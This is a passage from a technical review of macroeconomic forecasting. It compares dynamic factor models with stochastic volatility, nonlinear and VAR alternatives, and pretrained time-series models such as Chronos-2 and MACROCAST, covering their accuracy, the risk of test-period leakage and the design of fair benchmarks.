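The new model improves inflation density forecasts by 33 percent over the two-factor benchmark and 43 percent over the four-factor one. Its point forecasts of the federal funds rate are 6 percent worse than one benchmark's and 4 percent better than the other's. For GDP, no version of the new model had a lower RMSFE than the four-factor benchmark.

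Comparing models with the same number of factors isolates the effect of the new features, so it is the right comparison for researchers who want to know what common volatility factors contribute. Forecasters who want the most accurate model should compare the new model with the strongest benchmark for each series. They also need a rule that would have selected that benchmark from the data available at the time.

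### A nonlinear model against a linear one

In a standard DFM, a series responds to a factor in a straight line, so doubling a fall in the factor doubles its effect. Interest rates near zero do not behave this way, because the central bank has little room to cut further. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (Tony Chernis, Niko Hauzenberger, Haroon Mumtaz and Michael Pfarrhofer, 2025) replaces each straight line with a smooth curve estimated from the data. A Gaussian process is a prior over such curves, under which similar factor values usually produce similar responses. The factors still follow an ordinary vector autoregression.

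The multiplicative version lets factors interact, so the effect of one can depend on the level of another. The additive version gives each factor its own curve and adds the curves up. Interactions take a lot of computation. With eight factors and four building-block functions per factor, the multiplicative version needs 4⁸ = 65,536 terms for each series, while the additive version needs 64 with eight functions per factor. The two versions forecast about equally well.

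Chernis and colleagues compared 16 models with two, four or eight factors, with and without stochastic volatility. They used the same 105 series and four targets as Mumtaz and Velasco. Their benchmark was a linear DFM with four factors and stochastic volatility in the factor shocks. It is simpler than Mumtaz and Velasco's benchmark because the idiosyncratic components have constant variance and no autoregression.

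One quarter ahead, the best nonlinear model improved on the benchmark's energy score by 1 percent for 1992 to 2007, about 9 percent for 1992 to 2019 and nearly 14 percent for 1992 to 2023. The energy score generalises the CRPS to the joint forecast of all four targets. The periods overlap, so these figures do not isolate the years after 2007, but the growing gain indicates that most of it came from the financial crisis, near-zero interest rates and the pandemic.

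Most of the improvement in individual forecasts was for the federal funds rate. One quarter ahead, the best nonlinear model's CRPS for that rate was almost 14 percent below the benchmark's. The best gain for GDP was about 7 percent and not statistically significant, and employment forecasts did not improve at that horizon. This pattern fits the idea that nonlinearity helps mainly when interest rates are close to zero.

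The next table gives energy score ratios for 1992–2007, for two-factor models with stochastic volatility, relative to the four-factor benchmark.

| Model | One quarter | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Nonlinear, additive | 1.004 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.953 |

For forecasts one quarter ahead, the linear model with two factors was 4 percent more accurate than the chosen benchmark. The nonlinear models were 3 to 5 percent less accurate than this two-factor model one quarter ahead, about as accurate one year ahead, and 3 percent more accurate two years ahead. Nonlinearity therefore helped only at the longest horizon in those fairly calm years.

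The same set of models also isolates the effect of stochastic volatility in the factor shocks. Adding it to the two-factor linear model, with no other changes, lowered the energy score by about 2 percent at every horizon over 1992–2007. That period, however, had no deep recession.

### A vector autoregression as the benchmark

Hiraki and colleagues chose a different benchmark, a Bayesian vector autoregression with stochastic volatility. It has 20 quarterly series and four lags, and a prior shrinks most of its 1,600 lag coefficients toward zero. Their new model keeps these lags and adds to the shocks three common factors with their own dynamics and volatility. The expected value of each series depends on the volatility of its shocks, and volatility can respond to the sign of the factor shocks, a feature called leverage.

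This design tests whether common factors in the shocks improve a model that already uses past values of every series, not whether the new model beats a DFM with SV. It also can't show whether a large panel helps, because both models use the same 20 series.

The forecasts start in 2000. The paper reports percentage reductions in squared error. The table shows these as RMSFE ratios for the full model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts. Each crisis period lasts eight quarters.

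| Target | 2000–2024 without the crisis periods | 2008–2009 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Employment | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Consumption price index | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Three-month Treasury rate minus federal funds rate | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The new model was much better for interest rates in both crises, but its errors for the federal funds rate were 17 percent larger in ordinary times. It improved forecasts of the interest rate spread in all three periods but worsened GDP forecasts in both crises. The gain for the federal funds rate in 2008–2009 also depended on the horizon, and four quarters ahead the model's RMSFE was 40 percent higher than the benchmark's.

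Hiraki and colleagues ran eight versions of their model, so the effect of the factors can be separated from that of the other features. For the interest rate spread in 2020–2021, the full model's squared error was 82 percent lower than the vector autoregression's. However, it was 9 percent higher than that of a version with the factors but without leverage or volatility effects on the mean, so the factor structure accounts for the whole gain there. In 2008–2009, leverage and volatility effects on the mean did help, together cutting the squared error by 14 percent for GDP and 17 percent for employment relative to the version without them.

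The vector autoregression was a strong benchmark. Over the whole period, the full model was significantly more accurate than this benchmark at the 5 percent level for 3 of the 20 series one quarter ahead, and chance alone would produce about one. A 90 percent model confidence set included the vector autoregression for 17 series under squared error and for 19 under the log of the forecast density.

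The new model's estimated lag coefficients are large mainly for each series' own past values, especially the latest. This suggests that an even simpler benchmark, 20 separate autoregressions with stochastic volatility, could also have captured much of the predictable movement, but Hiraki and colleagues did not include it.

### What a fair benchmark needs

Researchers usually try many versions of their own model and one version of the benchmark. Chernis and colleagues tried ten nonlinear versions. If all ten were exactly as accurate as the benchmark, and luck moved each measured accuracy ratio independently by about 3 percent, the best of the ten would appear about 5 percent more accurate on average. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of the same model make similar errors. For a fair test, researchers should still search over versions of the benchmark in a similar way, or use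 a rule that chooses every model's settings from data before each forecast date.

Chan and Zhang tested their DFM on 190 series from 19 countries against a simpler factor model that has no equation for how its factors evolve. Their model's RMSFE was 2.5 percent lower one quarter ahead and 4.3 percent lower one year ahead, but 1.6 percent higher two years ahead. Their model had two factors and the benchmark had one, the number its own selection rule gave, although a second factor lowered the benchmark's in-sample error by 6 to 7 percentage points. The models also differ in their volatility, their error correlations and the way they forecast several quarters ahead, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one difference.

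Arbitrary choices can also change forecast accuracy by as much as a new model's gain over the benchmark. The order of countries and indicators in the data should not affect forecasts, but it does in Chan and Zhang's model because the rule that identifies the factors depends on it. Reversing the order lowered the model's one-quarter-ahead RMSFE by 4 percent, more than its 2.5 percent lead over the benchmark.

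Mumtaz and Velasco's new model has Student-t shocks and their benchmark does not, so the pandemic was a much harder test for the benchmark. Comparing the new model with a benchmark that has Student-t shocks too would show how much of the new model's gain comes from its common volatility factors.

**Absolute scores.** Ratios alone would have made the employment result look like a great success. The breakdown is visible only because Mumtaz and Velasco also report the benchmark's own CRPS and RMSFE. Absolute scores also need enough digits for readers to check the ratios. In their comparison of tail forecasts, the quantile regression scores 0.004 for the lower tail of GDP growth, and the benchmark DFM's ratio to it is 0.75, which corresponds to a score of 0.003. The published ratios for this series are all multiples of 0.25, so they appear to have been calculated from the rounded scores. If so,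 the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.00.

Beating a DFM with SV is useful evidence only if the DFM forecasts well, and in earlier comparisons, factor models forecast many series less accurately than an autoregression did. None of these four papers reports a plain autoregression's point forecasts. The closest is Mumtaz and Velasco's quantile regression, which, for the federal funds rate, uses only that series' past values. Before the pandemic, their new model's score for the upper tail of the federal funds rate two years ahead was 37 percent better than the benchmark DFM's but 33 percent worse than the quantile regression's.

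## Comparisons with machine-learning and pretrained forecasting models

Researchers who test neural networks on economic data also use factor models as benchmarks, but usually simpler ones than the DFM with SV. In the two main comparisons on FRED-MD, they use a factor-augmented autoregression without stochastic volatility and evaluate only point forecasts.

Neural networks had a mixed record before 2025. A method built on a recurrent network, which reads a series one period at a time and keeps a running summary of it, won the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 series from many fields. Macroeconomic series are fewer and shorter, which makes a flexible model harder to estimate. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar tested two established methods on 120 FRED-MD series: a small neural network that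 predicts a series from its last twelve values, and Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the predictions of 250 small decision trees. One month ahead, the median RMSFE ratio to an AR(1) was 0.988 for the network and 1.017 for the trees, against 0.965 for a model with one common factor. The highest ratio for any series was 1.91 for the network and 1.10 for the factor model.

### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

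A forecaster normally estimates an autoregression on the series to be forecast. With a pretrained time-series model, the developers estimate the coefficients once, on a huge collection of series from retail, energy, transport and other fields. Given the history of a new series, the model returns a forecast without further estimation. *Chronos-2* (Guerron, 2026) also describes an intermediate type, a single network trained on one set of related series.

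Most pretrained models are transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. The network cuts the history into blocks of consecutive observations and weights the blocks by how relevant they are to the forecast. Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, explain this step, called attention, for economists. From each block the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight of block $j$ in the calculation for block $i$ depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

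$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^\top k_l)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Suppose the latest block's query matches the keys of three blocks with scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the blocks' values are 3, 1 and −2, the weighted average is 2.1. A different recent history would produce a different query. If that query's scores were 0, 1 and 2, the weighted average of the same values would be −0.8.

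An autoregression would apply the same coefficients in both cases. Attention therefore resembles an autoregression whose lag weights depend on recent history. Chen and Wang also make this connection. A real network repeats the calculation with many sets of weights and many layers.

Chronos-2, a model from Amazon with 120 million parameters, can also forecast several series together. It alternates between relating different dates within one series and different series at the same date. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests the model on the components of the German consumer price index from 2021 to 2025. When the model forecast each component separately, it was about as accurate as standard statistical methods such as AutoARIMA. Forecasting them jointly was more accurate, which suggests that the components share movements that a univariate method misses.

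### Six pretrained models against econometric models

Carriero and colleagues compared six pretrained models with an AR(1), the one-factor model and a Bayesian VAR. They re-estimated the econometric models every month on revised data and scored forecasts for 1985 to 2019. Only three of the pretrained models were competitive with the AR(1): Salesforce's Moirai, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos. The paper's August 2026 revision added newer versions of Moirai and Chronos. The table gives median RMSFE ratios to the AR(1), and the last column gives the ratio for each model's worst series.

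| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-augmented autoregression | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.10 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.16 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.48 |
| Moirai, first version | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.44 |
| Moirai, second version | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 1.07 |
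| Chronos, first version | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.09 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.10 |

Chronos-2 was the most accurate model at every horizon, with a median ratio 2 to 4 percent below the factor model's. The first versions were about as accurate as the econometric models but less reliable. Lag-Llama, one of the three weaker models, had the worst result, with an error for one series more than seven times the AR(1)'s.

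Carriero and colleagues also combined the two approaches by forecasting each series with the Bayesian VAR, using a pretrained model to predict the VAR's next error from its past errors, and adding the two forecasts. One month ahead, the combination with the first version of Moirai had a median ratio of 0.973, compared with 0.983 for the VAR alone. Its worst ratio was 1.14, compared with 1.44 for Moirai alone. At twelve months, the combination was no better than the VAR.

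They explain the short-horizon gain by comparing where each model does well. Across the 120 series, the correlation between the VAR's ratios and those of TimesFM was 0.07 at one month and 0.59 at six. The two models therefore do well on different series at short horizons. This does not show that their errors for the same series in the same month are unrelated, which matters more for combining their forecasts.

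Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) compared Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. According to the summary in *MACROCAST*, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. Further training on a short macroeconomic sample made it less accurate for most combinations of series and horizon. Carriero and colleagues found only marginal gains from such training.

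### When the training data include the test period

Crises are also when hindsight helps most, and a pretrained model's training data may include the months that a researcher later uses it to forecast. The training data carry no dates, so the researcher cannot cut them off at 1984, and retraining a large model for every forecast date costs too much. At least three of the models that Carriero and colleagues compared had many of the target series in their training data.

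Carriero and colleagues measured how much hindsight could matter by re-estimating the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on all the data through December 2022 and repeating the 1985–2019 forecasts. Both models then beat the AR(1) for most series at most horizons and were clearly more accurate than Moirai and TimesFM.

The experiment does not measure how much the pretrained models gained from hindsight. The VAR has 721 coefficients per equation and fewer than 800 months of data, so it can fit much of the test period directly when it is estimated on that period. A pretrained model learns from billions of observations, so any one economic series has little influence on it. The factor model's improvement is more informative than the VAR's because each of its regressions has only a few coefficients.

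Across the housing series, TimesFM had a median ratio of 0.555 for forecasts twelve months ahead, largely because it predicted the collapse of 2007–2009. It may have done so because it is an unusually good model or because its training data included the collapse, so leakage is hard to rule out.

Economic and financial series made up only about 0.1 percent of the training data for Moirai, a pretrained forecasting model. To build BISTRO, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) trained Moirai further on 4,925 macroeconomic series from 63 economies. *BISTRO* (2026), an article in the bank's quarterly review, illustrates the result with US inflation in 2021. In March, BISTRO and an AR(1) both forecast inflation close to 2 percent. From June, BISTRO forecast that high inflation would persist, while the AR(1) forecast a return to the historical average.

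The 2021 surge was in BISTRO's training data. The economists argue that the model had not memorised the surge, because it never saw the series labelled as inflation, it saw monthly changes instead of annual ones, and it would have reproduced the surge exactly if it had memorised it. These points rule out perfect recall but not partial recall, so the episode is weak evidence that BISTRO can forecast a new kind of inflation.

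Koyuncu and colleagues also held out 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24 from BISTRO's further training as test periods. For US inflation, BISTRO beat the AR(1) at three, six and twelve months but not at one month. In advanced economies outside the United States and the euro area, it was about as accurate as the AR(1), partly because of large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023–24.

This is a better test, but for 1995, 2005 and 2015 the training data still included the years after the test period. The price level in January 1996, for example, reveals how much prices rose during 1995. The only benchmarks were the original Moirai and an AR(1) with coefficients fixed during each test period, so the comparison does not show whether BISTRO can beat a factor model.

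### MACROCAST and training on simulated data

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar built MACROCAST to avoid this problem and to prevent the model from learning from revised figures that were not available at the time. It is a recurrent network with about one million parameters, small enough to retrain for every data vintage. They first trained it on about ten million simulated series with trends, cycles, sudden shifts, spikes and changing volatility. This stage used no observed data and took about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

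The second stage adapts the network to the economy as it looked at each forecast date. For the vintage of March 2008, for example, it works as follows:

1. Estimate several models on that vintage alone: a factor model with up to three factors, Bayesian VARs and a separate autoregression for each series.
2. Simulate artificial histories of 400 months from each model. For the factor model, this means drawing factor shocks, running the factors forward, multiplying them by the loadings and adding noise.
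3. Create more histories by joining randomly chosen stretches of the vintage itself. Together, the two steps give 2,100 panels, 300 of them from the factor model.
4. Cut random 240-month stretches from these panels, hide the last months, and adjust the network to predict them better.
5. Feed the actual March 2008 vintage into the adjusted network and record its forecasts.

The adjustment takes about nine minutes, and the whole update takes less than 45 minutes. The factor model is both a source of training data and, in a different form, a benchmark. Training on panels from several models may make the network behave like a combination of them, using shared movements where they help and a series' own past elsewhere.

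The simulated factor panels have independent idiosyncratic noise with constant variance, so they lack both features that distinguish a DFM with SV. In the second stage, only the panels joined from real data contain calm and volatile periods. A DFM with SV could generate more realistic simulated panels.

Chib and Tan (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, estimate a structural model of the whole economy on an early part of the sample, simulate millions of artificial panels from it, and train a transformer on a mix of these panels and real data.

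A little hindsight remains in MACROCAST because its developers used the official transformation codes, which McCracken and Ng chose from revised data long after the first forecast date. Every model in the test uses the same codes, so they probably do not favour MACROCAST over the factor model.

### Results on real vintages

The MACROCAST test covers 123 FRED-MD series and every vintage from August 1999 to December 2024. The developers scored the forecasts against figures released about six months after the target month and left out targets in the first half of 2020. Their "DFM" benchmark is a factor-augmented autoregression with up to eight factors. The table gives median RMSFE ratios to an AR(1).

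| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-augmented autoregression | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Moirai, second version | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

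The factor model improves on the AR(1) by about 2 percent for the current and next month but is slightly worse from three months on. MACROCAST's median is 0.8 percent below the factor model's at one month, 1.7 percent below at three months and 1.2 percent below at twelve months.

These leads are small enough to depend on how the benchmark is set up. The rule that chose the number of factors can choose too many. With 500 to 800 months of data, estimating eight extra coefficients raises the RMSFE by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 percent, about as much as MACROCAST's lead at one month. The AR(1) is also an easy benchmark, and the test includes no autoregression with a longer set of lags chosen from the data, so some of MACROCAST's 3 percent gain one month ahead may be achievable using only each series' own past.

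MACROCAST's consistency across series is more impressive than its median performance. It beat the AR(1) for 86 percent of series one month ahead and about 75 percent twelve months ahead, while the Bayesian VAR did so for 53 and 17 percent. One month ahead, MACROCAST's error was more than 10 percent above the AR(1)'s for only about 1 percent of series. Twelve months ahead, the econometric models had errors that far above the AR(1)'s for about one series in four. MACROCAST's gains were statistically significant at the 10 percent level for more than half of the series only in forecasts of the current and next month.

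Chronos-2's lead over the factor model was much smaller here than in the 1985–2019 test, at 0.2 percent instead of 2.1 percent one month ahead and 1.1 percent instead of 4.4 percent three months ahead. The smaller lead is consistent with pretrained models benefiting from revised data, but the two tests also cover different years and use different numbers of factors, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Chronos-2's training data may also include part of the later test period.

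The developers also tracked MACROCAST's accuracy over time for five well-known series. Its largest gains over the AR(1) came around the 2001 recession and in 2008–2009. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calm mid-2000s and in 2016–2019. Factor models show a similar pattern, and in both cases the full-period ratios depend on a few turbulent years.

### Payrolls, interest rates and housing

The medians hide large differences between series. The next table gives RMSFE ratios to the AR(1) from *MACROCAST* for four of the five.

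| Target | Factor model, 1 month | Chronos-2, 1 month | MACROCAST, 1 month | Factor model, 12 months | Chronos-2, 12 months | MACROCAST, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.747 | 1.022 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Industrial production | 0.967 | 1.011 | 0.987 | 1.023 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.958 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.576 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 1.038 | 1.009 | 0.989 |

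The factor model cut the one-month error for payrolls by 13 percent, and MACROCAST cut it by 25 percent. For industrial production, the factor model was more accurate than either pretrained model at one month. For unemployment, the Bayesian VAR's ratio of 0.814 was almost as good as that of Chronos-2, the best pretrained model.

The factor model's error for the federal funds rate was 58 percent larger than the AR(1)'s. The developers attribute the econometric models' poor results for interest rates to the difficulty of fitting series that behave almost like random walks. Assuming constant variance may add to the problem. The rate moved by several percentage points in some months of 1980 and barely moved from 2009 to 2015, so least squares gives the early 1980s most of the influence over the coefficients. A DFM with SV would give the volatile months much less weight, which might reduce its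 point forecast errors.

MACROCAST's gain for the federal funds rate also depends on the period. It forecast the rate much better than the AR(1) during the cuts of 2008–2009 but much worse during the steady increases of 2022–2023.

For housing, Chronos-2's median ratio fell from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve. MACROCAST's fell only from 0.959 to 0.921, and the factor model's rose from 0.936 to 1.023. MACROCAST's developers suggest that the advantage of Chronos-2, the larger model, could partly come from its training data. The two models differ in size, design and training, so the twelve-month gap between them does not measure the effect of hindsight alone.

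### The missing comparison of density forecasts

Neither *MACROCAST* nor Carriero and colleagues include a DFM with SV, and neither scores density forecasts. Their comparisons therefore leave out the main advantage of stochastic volatility, which can be as large as the differences they find between point forecasts.

Suppose again that half of all quarters are calm, with an error variance of 1, and half are turbulent, with a variance of 4. A forecast that always uses the average variance has a mean CRPS of 0.871. One that uses the right variance in each quarter has a mean CRPS of 0.846, about 3 percent lower. Suppose a pretrained model has errors 2 percent smaller than those of a DFM with SV, but its forecast ranges never change. Its mean CRPS would be 0.854, so it would have a lower RMSFE than the DFM but a higher CRPS.

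The pretrained model MACROCAST forecasts nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. These depend on recent data, so its forecast ranges can widen after large shocks. Without scores for these forecasts, it is unclear whether the ranges widen quickly enough, or whether they narrow again after a single outlier. The quantiles also leave out the most extreme outcomes, such as a fall in output with a 5 percent probability.

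A fair test would need few new methods. Researchers could compute the same nine quantiles from the simulated futures of a DFM with SV, then score both models with the pinball loss on the same vintages. They could also include an autoregression with stochastic volatility as a second benchmark. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues needed half an hour per vintage for 29 series. At that rate, the 305 vintages in the MACROCAST test would take about 150 hours of computing. A model of 123 series would take several times longer, but the vintages can run in parallel.

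Policymakers also ask some questions that cannot be answered with separate quantiles for each series and month. The probability that output falls while inflation stays high depends on how the two series move together, and a range for growth over a whole year depends on how successive months move together. A DFM with SV simulates all the series jointly over the whole forecast period, so its simulations include both relationships. To compare a pretrained model with it on such questions, researchers would need joint simulations from both models and a joint score such as the energy score.
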